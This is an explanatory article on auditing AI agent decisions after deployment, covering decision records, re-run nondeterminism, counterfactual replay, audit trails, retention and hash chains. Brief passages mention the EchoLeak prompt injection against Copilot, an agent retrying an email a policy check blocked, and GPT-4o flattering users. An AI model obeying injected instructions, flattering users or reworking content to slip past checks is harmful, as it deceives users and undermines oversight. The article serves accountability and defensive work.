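# Auditing AI decisions after deployment: governed inspection and full disclosure

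## What it means to audit an AI decision

Auditing an AI decision means using the record it left to work out what the system did, then judging that against a rule already in force at the time. AI systems now make or prepare decisions that people used to make, such as whether an insurer pays a claim, which applicant gets an interview, or what a company writes to a customer. Some of these systems only produce an answer. Others, called AI agents, also act on it by calling software tools that send messages, move money or change files. The decision takes seconds, and if someone later finds or suspects that it went wrong, only the record is left to examine.

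Accountants, hospitals and schools used audits long before AI. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) describe an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against predefined standards. Auditability is a system's capacity to be evaluated in this way, and they apply the term to the system's whole life, from development and testing to maintenance. In the narrower sense that applies to a single decision, a system is auditable if someone other than its operator can reconstruct the decision afterwards and check it.

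Definitions of auditing written with AI agents in mind often allow only authorised parties to inspect the records. Much of the dispute over AI records is about who authorises these parties and why everyone else should accept their word.

A decision record is everything stored about one decision: the inputs, the model's version, instructions, tool calls and output, and any actions people took during the process. An audit trail lists these records in chronological order, along with any changes people made to the system between decisions.

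### One email, four properties

People often use auditability interchangeably with transparency, explanation and accountability. Verma and colleagues define transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) adds that the operator "pushes" this information out without waiting for a request, whereas a person who wants to challenge a decision has to "pull" what she needs. Explanation makes a process understandable to a human. Accountability is a relationship between people or institutions. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face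 consequences.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have.

Suppose the company has published the name of the model, the code that connects it to the mail server, and the privacy policy, but its log records only a time and an address for this email. The system is transparent but not auditable, because nobody can find out which customer records the agent had open when it wrote the message.

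Or suppose the employee asks the agent why it included the information, and the agent answers that the recipient had requested a full account summary. That explanation is plausible, but without the stored inputs she cannot tell whether the recipient made the request.

Now suppose the company publishes nothing but keeps a full record, which an outside auditor may read in confidence. In a variant of the case described by Nian and colleagues, the auditor finds that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent tried again with modified content, and a human approved the second attempt. This decision is auditable even though neither the recipient nor the public has seen the record. Verma and colleagues say more generally that a system can be open to independent evaluation whether or not it is transparent or explainable, though both properties make the auditor's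 work easier.

An auditor can establish a breach without anyone being held accountable for it. This happens when the finding goes to a manager who doesn't have to reply to anyone, and no customer, regulator or court can demand an answer.

Nian and colleagues say that accountability is impossible without auditability. This follows almost directly from their definition of accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. As a statement about law, it is a little too strong. Strict liability could make the company pay for the leak without anyone reconstructing how it happened. But paying would not establish whether the fault lay with the model, the policy check or the human who clicked "approve", so it would do little to prevent the next leak.

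### Who asks, and what they ask

The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts a system built on it to use. In the email case these will often be two different companies, and other parties also have an interest in the record.

| Party | In the email case | The question they bring to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Did the model misbehave, and will it do so for other customers? |
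| Deployer | The company whose agent sent the email | Did our instructions, permissions or approval step let this happen? |
| Affected person | The customer whose information went out | What happened to my data, on what grounds, and how do I contest it? |
| Auditor | An outside examiner | Did the action meet the stated rule, and can I trust the evidence? |
| Regulator | A data protection authority | Did anyone break the law, and is this one case or a pattern? |
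| Court | A judge hearing the customer's claim | Who is liable, and what can each side prove? |
| Public | Everyone else | Should companies use such systems at all, and do the overseers do their job? |

No single document answers all seven. The developer may need the exact text that the model received, which would mean nothing to most customers. The public needs totals and findings, and has little use for one stranger's email. Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, found that people in health care also want explanations of different things for different reasons. Williams and colleagues turn this into a checklist for any scheme of accountability: who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why, and by what mechanism. No one can say how much transparency or explanation a case requires until those questions are answered.

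The affected person is in the weakest position. The customer in the example does not receive the email and may never learn that it exists. She cannot request information about a decision she has not heard of, so someone must have a duty to tell her.

Auditors are either internal or external. A company's internal team knows the system and can improve it early, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because every organisation runs them differently and partly because the results are rarely shared outside the organisation. External auditors (specialist firms, standards bodies, researchers, civil society groups) avoid this credibility problem, but they need someone to grant them access.

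### From scores to agents

The debate over auditing AI developed around systems simpler than agents. The best-known early case is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores and reported that they were biased against defendants of colour, which the software's maker disputed. COMPAS produced each score from a set of facts about one person. An outsider with enough scores and records of later outcomes could look for a pattern without knowing much about how the program produced any individual score.

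Many guidelines followed, and most asked for transparency and explainability. In 2022 Williams and colleagues complained that these terms were still aspirations, with no specific content and no means of enforcement. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has turned some of them into legal duties.

Agents change what there is to audit because, as Nian and colleagues note, they take actions such as deleting files, sending messages and issuing payments. One run may consist of many such steps, some of them handed to other agents. Comparing thousands of outputs may still uncover bias, but it will not establish why an agent sent a particular email. For that, an investigator needs a record of the steps in the run. In April 2026, Nian and colleagues judged that most deployed agent systems could not reliably provide one, because retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between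 agents were often missing from the logs.

An AI system's decisions still need auditing after deployment, even if the system was carefully tested before release, because a test covers only the system as it was that day. Suppose the deployer tests the email agent in March, when it can read customer records and draft text. In April an engineer connects it to the mail server, so it can send its drafts. In May the developer replaces the model but keeps the product name. In June a customer pastes a paragraph into a complaint form, and the model mistakes it for an instruction. Nobody tested that combination of changes and input, or could have listed all the others like it in advance. Testing before release is still worth doing, since Verma and colleagues point out that an external audit that comes only after deployment can delay the remedy while harm spreads.

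Nian and colleagues describe how what an inspector can see is limited at each stage. Before deployment, she can examine code and configuration, but not what the system will actually do. During a run, software can watch and block actions, but only within the environment it controls. Afterwards, investigators can gather evidence from several systems, but they cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured. An audit after the event therefore depends on what someone chose to keep beforehand.

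### Three regimes for the record

Once a record exists, someone has to decide who may read it. There are three broad answers.

Under operator secrecy, the company that runs the system keeps the records, chooses who sees them and investigates itself. This is the default when no law or contract requires otherwise. It is meant to protect trade secrets and the customers whose data is in the records, and to allow fast investigations, since the engineers who know the system need nobody's permission to look. Outsiders get the company's account of events but have no way to check it.

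Full disclosure, also called radical transparency, means making all records of a system's decisions public. Clément Delangue, who heads the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has demanded this kind of disclosure for agent traces, the stored sequences of an agent's instructions, reasoning text, actions and results. Advocates argue that readers can then examine the evidence themselves instead of relying on an auditor who could be captured or misled, and that outsiders may spot what paid inspectors missed. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, traces the underlying attitude to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted lawmakers to presume that every man is disposed to be guilty. In the email case, however, the full record includes the information that leaked, so publishing the record would repeat the leak to a far larger audience.

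Governed inspection gives access to records under rules that specify who may see which records, for what purpose, and who oversees the inspectors. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued for a similar approach, which he called "qualified transparency". In the example, the auditor would read the entire record, the customer would learn what information about her was sent out, the regulator would see how often such breaches occur, and the public would read the finding. An inspector may be able to establish some facts without opening the record. Joshua Kroll and colleagues, whom Williams and colleagues quote, observed in 2017 that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process was fair.

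Governed inspection is meant to produce a verdict without public disclosure of the evidence. It is the hardest of the three approaches to build. It needs competent inspectors whom the operator does not control, and the public has to accept conclusions drawn from evidence it cannot see. If the rules are weak or the inspectors are timid, it amounts to operator secrecy with formal certification.

### Why disclosure is not yet assessment

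The best-known argument that publication is not enough comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she attacked the assumption that transparency and trust go together. She argued that people who know that everything they write will become public may shade the truth, and that head teachers and employers will write bland, uninformative reports. Nguyen thinks the damage can go further, because experts under public scrutiny may also change what they do, taking only actions they can justify to non-experts. His example is the ranking of charities by low overhead, a figure that any donor can understand, which pushed charities to cut staff they needed.

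A second point, from O'Neill's later work, bears more directly on AI records. As Ordish and colleagues summarise it, O'Neill (2004), *Accountability, trust and informed consent in medical practice and research*, argues that duties of transparency are only duties to disclose, with no regard for communication. A body can fully meet a transparency requirement with material that is irrelevant to its readers or beyond their understanding. Nguyen gives the example of an economist who dumps spreadsheets on a public server, where the data are available but hardly anyone can use them to decide anything.

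Raw records are faithful but hard to read, and summarizing them involves choices that the reader cannot see. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gave the example of school league tables. Parents can read the tables easily, but only because the compilers have assumed that a given exam grade is worth the same in every subject. O'Neill said that people need evidence to judge whether a particular claim or institution deserves trust, and that many systems of accountability do not give non-experts any.

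The worry about shaded truth applies only partly to AI. Ordinary software records an agent's tool calls and has no reputation to protect, but the manager who notes why she approved the email and the engineer who drafts the incident report do. The worry about unusable disclosure applies fully, because one agent run can fill more pages than any customer will read.

A fair defence of publication is that not everyone has to understand the spreadsheets, because one outside economist who does can explain them to the rest, much as ProPublica's reporters did with court scores. So O'Neill's argument refutes the claim that publishing is sufficient, but leaves open whether it is useful. It also establishes that somebody must make the records fit to judge, and that this work costs money. *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), by a member of a Royal Society study group on open research, reports the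 group's conclusion that data must be accessible, intelligible, assessable and reusable, and that large-scale disclosure usually fails to make them so. It estimates that preparing research data properly takes between 1 and 10% of research funding.

Part of auditing an AI agent is stating precisely what the audit should settle. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. The claim that every email with an attachment the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with a named policy can be auditable, if it also specifies the records and the verdict rule. Even then, the auditor may be unable to conclude either "complied"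 or "violated". If a required record is lost and the surviving ones do not prove a violation, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor can do no more than name the missing record.

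## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision

An example helps show which records an auditor will need. Suppose a homeowner claims €4,200 from her insurer on 14 May for water damage after a pipe bursts. The insurer's AI agent, which runs on an outside developer's model, reads the claim form and the plumber's report and retrieves the policy documents. It then sends the details to a fraud-scoring tool run by a third company, which returns a score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent denies the claim, and the denial letter gives the reason as gradual leakage, which the policy excludes.

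Six weeks later the homeowner's complaint reaches an investigator, who asks for the decision record.

| Field | In this claim | What the investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The developer's exact release identifier | She can't tell whether the insurer ever tested the model that denied the claim |
| System instructions | The insurer's standing orders to the agent, such as "send any score above 0.7 to a claims handler" | She can't distinguish a bad rule from a good rule that the agent ignored |
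| Input | The claim form, photographs and plumber's report, as the model received them | She can't tell whether the agent overlooked the report or never got it |
| Retrieved documents | The policy passages and their edition | The agent may have applied last year's exclusions, and nobody would know |
| Tool calls and results | The data sent to the fraud tool, the tool's version, the score of 0.81 | She can't tell a faulty score from a sound score about the wrong customer |
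| Sampling settings | Temperature and random seed, which govern how much chance enters the model's choice of words | She can't set up a fair re-run |
| Reasoning text | What the model wrote before it decided | She loses her best lead on which evidence mattered |
| Output | The denial, the letter, and the entry in the claims system | She can't check that the letter matches the decision |
| Human override | Who reviewed the denial, what they saw, what they changed | She can't tell whether a person decided anything |
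| Time | A timestamp for every step | She can't match the denial to the rules and versions in force that day |

For the input, the insurer has to store the finished text that went into the model, because the template that produced it may fill in different values each day. Meta's Llama 3.2, for example, has a template that inserts the current date. When Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran tests past midnight for *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, the change of date alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to give different answers on different machines.

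The human override field is of little use if it holds only a name and a tick. Passi and Singh (2026) studied coding agents in a computational biology laboratory. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they call oversight nominal when a reviewer gets an approval prompt but has too little visibility or control to act on it. Such a reviewer ends up taking the blame for failures that began elsewhere. If a claims handler approved the denial after four seconds, on a screen that left out the plumber's report, the investigator needs to know both facts.

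Reasoning text should be read with caution because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but an auditor can use it to decide where to look next.

### Showing what happened

The investigator can use the record to try to show what the agent did, to make it decide the claim again, or to find out what would have changed its decision. Showing what the agent did is the least demanding of these, but it still takes more than saved files. She has to know which request the score came from, and that the agent had the score before it wrote the letter. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for tracing agent failures, logs such links while the agent runs, tying each tool response to its call and each reasoning step to the observations it refers to.

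*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) measured how much the organisation of records matters, using 44 run records from agents that develop financial trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor had to find specific pieces of evidence in each record, with the same number of lookups every time. It found all of them when the files were arranged by stage of work and linked to one another, 43.2% when the files were unsorted, and 27.6% when it had only the final results. All 44 decisions could be replayed from the organised records, and none from the other two versions. The organised and unsorted versions held the same visible files, so missing data is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The study tested only one system and used a language model as the auditor, so the percentages may not carry over to an insurer.

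*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that tracing even a well-ordered record by hand can take too much work to be practical, since one run may contain hundreds of steps. The water damage claim has perhaps a dozen steps, but a month-long fraud inquiry by several agents would have far more.

### Re-running the decision

Re-running a decision means giving the same model the same inputs and seeing whether it denies the claim again. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same answer.

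Rerunning a prompt on the same model often gives a different answer, even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

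The cause starts with rounding, because computers store these numbers with limited precision and the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A model's answer depends on a vast number of such sums.

A chip that repeats the same sums in the same order gets the same result. But a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. This can slightly change the results. The differences are usually too small to matter, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference decides which one is chosen, and all the text after it can change. So the homeowner's denial could in principle depend on how many other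 people were using the model at that moment. The insurer's record would not show this, because only the company running the server knows the batch size.

Thinking Machines then rewrote the relevant calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The deterministic software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best deterministic version, which was still largely unoptimised.

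Hardware differences can also prevent an exact re-run. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size. According to Cooper and colleagues, its results show that one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition differed by up to 9% across 12 such configurations, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. The Thinking Machines fix doesn't cover a change of processor. Cooper and colleagues' own method fixes the order of the sums for every processor, and the layers it covers gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia hardware. Other parts of the model, including the attention calculation, still run on ordinary software. An investigator who wants an exact re-run should therefore also ask for the processor type and software version, which few decision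 records would contain.

The fraud tool can also change in six weeks. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes replaying an agent against a frozen tool response from replaying it against the live tool. If the investigator feeds the agent the stored 0.81, she tests how the agent handled the evidence it had. If she queries the tool again and it now returns 0.35, she learns about the tool or about changes to the customer's data since May. She also has to decide what counts as the same result, since the agent could deny the claim again but consult different documents, or the same documents in a different order. Before any replay, she must disconnect the mail server so that the agent doesn't send the homeowner a second letter.

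One way around the problem is to reuse the model's recorded output instead of regenerating it. The replay in *Reliable Before Profitable* took the judging component's original proposal from the record and re-ran only the checks around it. For the insurer, this would establish whether a denial with a score of 0.81 should have gone to a handler, but not whether the model would deny the claim again.

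Many re-runs show better than one whether a decision was typical of the system. If the agent denies the claim in 97 of 100 re-runs, the original denial was typical, and the few exceptions mean little. If it denies the claim in only 55, the homeowner's result was close to chance, and the insurer has to explain why it let a machine decide such a case alone. A re-run that doesn't reproduce the stored output can't prove that the output is genuine, but it is still useful evidence about the decision.

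### Finding what would have changed it

The homeowner probably cares more about why the agent denied her claim than about whether it would do so again. A common way to find out is to have a person or another language model read the transcript and identify the step that went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best such judges pick the right step about 14% of the time on the Who&When benchmark. This is hard partly because the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step that determined it. The agent wrote the denial last, but retrieving the wrong edition of the policy much earlier may have determined the outcome.

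The alternative is to change one thing and run the agent forward. *CausalFlow* defines the test for a failed run: replace one step with an alternative, re-execute everything after it, and see whether failure turns into success. Because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, Shah compares shares of outcomes instead of single results. In the insurance case, the effect of the fraud score would be

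effect = P(denial with score 0.81) − P(denial with score 0.30)

with everything before the score held as it was. If 93 of 100 continuations end in denial with the recorded score and 20 of 100 with the lower one, the effect is 0.73. This test doesn't need a perfect re-run, because random variation affects both groups. It does need the same model, and if the developer has withdrawn that version, no amount of logging at the insurer will bring it back.

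Re-running the whole case from the claim form would be slower, and the result would be harder to interpret. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that a full re-run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test, so it keeps the earlier steps fixed and edits only what the model sees at the decision in question. This requires a state the investigator can restart from: the conversation so far, the agent's memory, open files, and whatever the tools had stored. Transcripts written for people to read rarely include all of these.

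*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) used two language-model coders to classify 41 papers on agent failure. One coder found only one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three. Some methods define the decisive step as the one whose correction would flip the outcome, but then ask a model to guess which step that is without running anything.

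Causes can also combine. Suppose the agent denies the claim only when the score is high and the policy passage is out of date. Correcting either one reverses the denial, so testing one step at a time assigns full responsibility to each. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each factor adds across every order in which the factors could be introduced. In an artificial test with a known answer, two interacting steps received 0.44 and 0.45 and a third almost nothing, for a sum close to the true total of 0.91. Such numbers are less certain for a real claim, which has no known answer to check them against.

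The investigator also has to choose alternatives that ought to have been in place, such as the correct policy edition, and she can't make that choice by calculation. An instruction to approve every claim would also have changed the outcome, but nobody would call its absence the cause. To choose, she needs to know what the insurer had approved.

### Joining the technical record to the approvals

The information needed to reconstruct a decision is usually scattered across separate records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To find out which version was live and who had approved it, the bank has to search experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes recording technical events and human decisions together in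 one chronological trail.

Software records the technical events. During development, these include training runs starting, evaluations, and datasets being registered. At deployment, they include completed releases, changes to which users have access to the system, and configuration changes, such as a new prompt template. In operation, they include requests and responses, safety filter triggers, and incidents being opened and closed. People record the other events, which are of three types. An approval authorises something, such as a release or the use of a dataset. A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a person's statement that a condition holds, for instance that the evaluation was complete. Each of these three records must include the person responsible, the reason, the systems it applies to and any limits.

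Suppose the insurer's trail contains these entries:

| Date | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Approval | The head of claims allows the agent to deny claims up to €2,000 without a handler |
| 2 April | Risk waiver | She raises the limit to €5,000 for 30 days, to clear a backlog after a storm |
| 2 April | Configuration change | An engineer sets the limit to €5,000 |
| 14 May | Request and response | The agent denies a claim for €4,200 |

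The waiver expired at the start of May, but nobody reset the limit. The denial looks authorised if an investigator checks only the configuration, and the waiver, which is in an email archive, doesn't show how the agent was configured. She needs both records, with their dates, to see that the agent had no authority to deny this claim without a handler, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

Ojewale and colleagues divide the system that produces such a trail into three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to existing tools emit events, and people enter their decisions through a form. The store layer keeps the events in an append-only log that makes later changes detectable. The use layer lets auditors filter the log, check its integrity and export part of it as evidence, and it can also log their access. All events share a few core fields, including the time, the person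 or program that acted, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The identifiers let an auditor find every event about one deployment among millions of events. An industry can add its own rules, such as requiring the trail to show an approval before a high-risk system goes live.

Ojewale and colleagues implemented their audit trail as a small open-source Python library, which they present as a proof of concept. For each request, it stores a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the text, and optionally a brief preview. An investigator could use the hash to confirm that a stored claim file is the original, but she couldn't recover the plumber's report from it. So the trail works best as an index to full decision records kept elsewhere under tighter access. They also say that a sequence of events doesn't establish that one caused another, and that the bank would still have to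 interview its staff. They leave the question of whether auditors would use such trails well to future field studies.

### What incident investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts with the possible causes of an incident and works back to the information needed to test each one. It borrows this approach from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, and sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training data and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handled these factors, though the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

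The last group divides into observation, understanding, decision-making and action. If the plumber's report described a sudden burst, the agent may have skipped the attachment, or read the word "corrosion" as proof of a slow leak. It may have understood the report but given more weight to the fraud score. Or it may have decided to deny a different claim and entered the wrong number. The homeowner gets the same letter in all four cases, but the insurer would need a different fix for each.

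Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep and hand over if investigators ask.

| Kind of information | Put in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times, location and anonymised user and session identifiers |
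| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings such as temperature and seed | Training and evaluation documents, a log of changes for each version, and a secure way to reach the system itself in severe cases |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, powers, access requirements and collection of user data | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

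Investigators need a change log to work out whether several changes combined to cause a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their test case, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get the assistant to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public advisories describe what happened. But Ezell and colleagues still couldn't tell whether the model had misclassified the hidden text as a user's request or had classified it as malicious and followed it anyway. They would need the email as the model received it, the model's reasoning text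 and the documentation of Copilot's defences to settle that and to judge whether the fix was adequate.

### Records across several firms

Even for the water damage claim, no single company has everything on these lists. The insurer has the instructions and the letter. The developer knows which hardware and model version served the request, and the fraud-scoring company knows why the score was 0.81. If the insurer also hires a specialist agent to search policy documents, a fourth company has the record of those searches.

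Handovers between agents can fail even when no agent malfunctions. Passi and Singh give the examples of an agent that doesn't request information it needs and one that passes on incomplete information. Suppose the search agent finds both the exclusion for gradual leaks and the clause that restores cover for sudden bursts, but returns only the exclusion. Its log would contain both clauses and the insurer's log only one, so an investigator would have to compare the logs to notice the omission.

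She also has to know on whose authority each agent acted. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes chains in which a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent, which calls a tool that calls another agent. Existing permission systems typically keep only the most recent caller in the chain. The fraud company's log would then show a request from a software agent but not that it originated with the claims department. Tallam proposes sending the whole chain with each request and letting each link pass on only part of its own authority. Tallam tested the core of this design in a reference implementation, where the evidence could be reconstructed in every trial, but has not yet evaluated the full system on a live agent benchmark.

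Companies may refuse to pool their logs, often for good commercial or legal reasons. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company instead publish a signed pointer, which gives the location and number of an event in its own log and a few harmless facts such as the model version. The insurer's record of the fraud score would then include a pointer to the matching entry at the scoring company, and an investigator with the right to see that entry would know what to request. This is a sensible minimum, but a pointer is only useful while the entry exists, so the contract between the two companies needs to set a common retention period.

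### How long to keep it

Current retention periods vary widely. When Ezell and colleagues checked in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Under a 30-day rule, the developer would have deleted its copy of the water damage claim before the complaint reached the investigator.

For text, storage is the smaller part of the problem. If a claim with its attachments takes 5 megabytes and an insurer handles 10,000 claims a day, it stores about 18 terabytes a year, which a large company can afford. Agents that work through a web browser and save an image of every page need far more storage. Searching the records also costs money.

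Privacy is the harder constraint. A claims archive contains addresses, bank details, photographs of people's homes and sometimes medical reports, and a single breach could expose all of it. The logs also record the work of claims handlers, so an employer could use the logs to time every approval. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want logs to favour metadata over raw text and to contain as little personal information as possible. This conflicts with Ezell and colleagues' recommendation to store complete inputs and outputs by default. An investigator with only metadata couldn't discover that the agent misread a plumber's report.

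Limiting how long complete logs are kept can resolve part of the conflict. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping them for an initial period and extending it when an investigation requires it, with longer periods for agents that handle money or do other risky work. An insurer could set the initial period to outlast its deadline for complaints and preserve the full record of any decision as soon as a complaint about it arrives. For other decisions, it could delete the documents when the period ends and keep the versions, approvals and timestamps. It would still lose documents needed to investigate some problems, such as a pattern of unfair denials that becomes visible only after three years. The EU's AI Act also limits the insurer's choices by requiring high-risk systems to log events automatically.

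Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer stores nothing unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements may make a thorough investigation impossible, and would restrict which customers qualify for them. An insurer with such an agreement needs to keep its own copy of every prompt and reply to be able to answer the homeowner in June.

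## Protecting the record against alteration

An insurer that keeps its own copy of every prompt and reply controls evidence that could be used against it. It can edit that copy, lose it, or deny that it ever existed. Two court cases about automated systems that predate today's AI agents involved evidence of this kind, and in both, outsiders learned the truth partly by chance.

### The Post Office and Tesla

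In 2000 the British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in branches that sub-postmasters ran under contract. If the cash in a branch fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. It suspended, dismissed or prosecuted some sub-postmasters. A group of 555 sued, saying that faults in the software had caused shortfalls, while the Post Office blamed carelessness or crime.

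Fujitsu, the technology company that ran Horizon, held the best evidence in an audit store that recorded what happened at each branch counter, down to the keystrokes. Software could write data to the store only once but read it many times. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that the Post Office did not consult this store before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. It relied instead on management reports from another system, Credence. To get extracts from the store, it had to ask Fujitsu, which charged for requests above a yearly number. Sub-postmasters could see only their own branch's logs, for 42 days at first and later for 60.

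At the Lepton branch in October 2012, Credence recorded the sub-postmaster as having reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment, and the Post Office charged him for it. He paid, but he denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. A later check of the audit store showed that he had not made it. Fraser remarked that if the sub-postmaster had paid without disputing the charge, the Post Office would have kept money it had no right to.

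The trial also established that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that an inserted transaction could look as if the sub-postmaster had made it. Fujitsu had tried to keep these powers from the court until shortly before the trial. The court learned their full extent because Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, gave evidence for the sub-postmasters. Nobody could say how often staff had changed accounts, because Fujitsu kept no logs of its most privileged users before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when someone logged on and off. Fraser concluded that faults in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts on numerous occasions.

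The key evidence in Benavides v. Tesla was a single file. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, its driver assistance system, switched on when he looked away from the road to retrieve a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Electrek (2025), the car took about three minutes to pack its video and sensor data into a "collision snapshot", upload the file to Tesla's server, which confirmed receipt, and delete its own copy.

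Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the snapshot. Testimony from its Autopilot team indicated that someone had probably deleted the copy in the company's central database too, as Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. But the Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's Autopilot computer, and the file deleted from it could be recovered. In October 2024 a hacker working with the plaintiffs searched a forensic copy of that computer and within minutes found the data and the server's confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along but that it had been unable to find it.

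The recovered data showed the car detecting a pedestrian about 116 feet away and planning a path through Angulo's parked truck. The plaintiffs said the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla said the same pictures proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette Law School (2025), Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages.

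Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the file on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving the data. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the dispute over the data had inflamed the jury and had no bearing on whether the car was defective. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla was expected to appeal (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

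For years, both groups of claimants had no record of their own to check against the operator's account. The confirmation stored in the wrecked car eventually served that purpose by chance. A tamper-evident log is designed to give outsiders a similar check, and the record they hold can be as small as 32 bytes. However, better cryptography would not have made the Post Office read its audit data.

### Hashes and hash chains

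A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same value, and even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who has kept a file's hash can check later whether the file has changed.

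A record's hash must be kept by someone other than the operator. If an insurer, for example, keeps a claim file and its hash in the same database, it can change the file and compute a new hash so that the two still match.

A hash chain protects the order of the entries as well as their content. The insurer's audit trail for the water damage claim had four entries: the approval, the 30-day waiver, the configuration change, and the denial in May, after the waiver had run out. To build the chain, the software joins each entry to the previous hash and hashes the result:

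ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ entryⱼ)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means "joined to", and the starting value ℓ₀ is a row of zeros. The final value, ℓ₄, depends on all four entries.

Suppose that in June a manager changes the waiver from 30 days to 60, so that it appears to cover the denial. This changes the second, third and fourth hashes. The manager can recompute them all to make the altered log internally consistent. But if the homeowner's lawyer received ℓ₄ in May, the new final value won't match hers.

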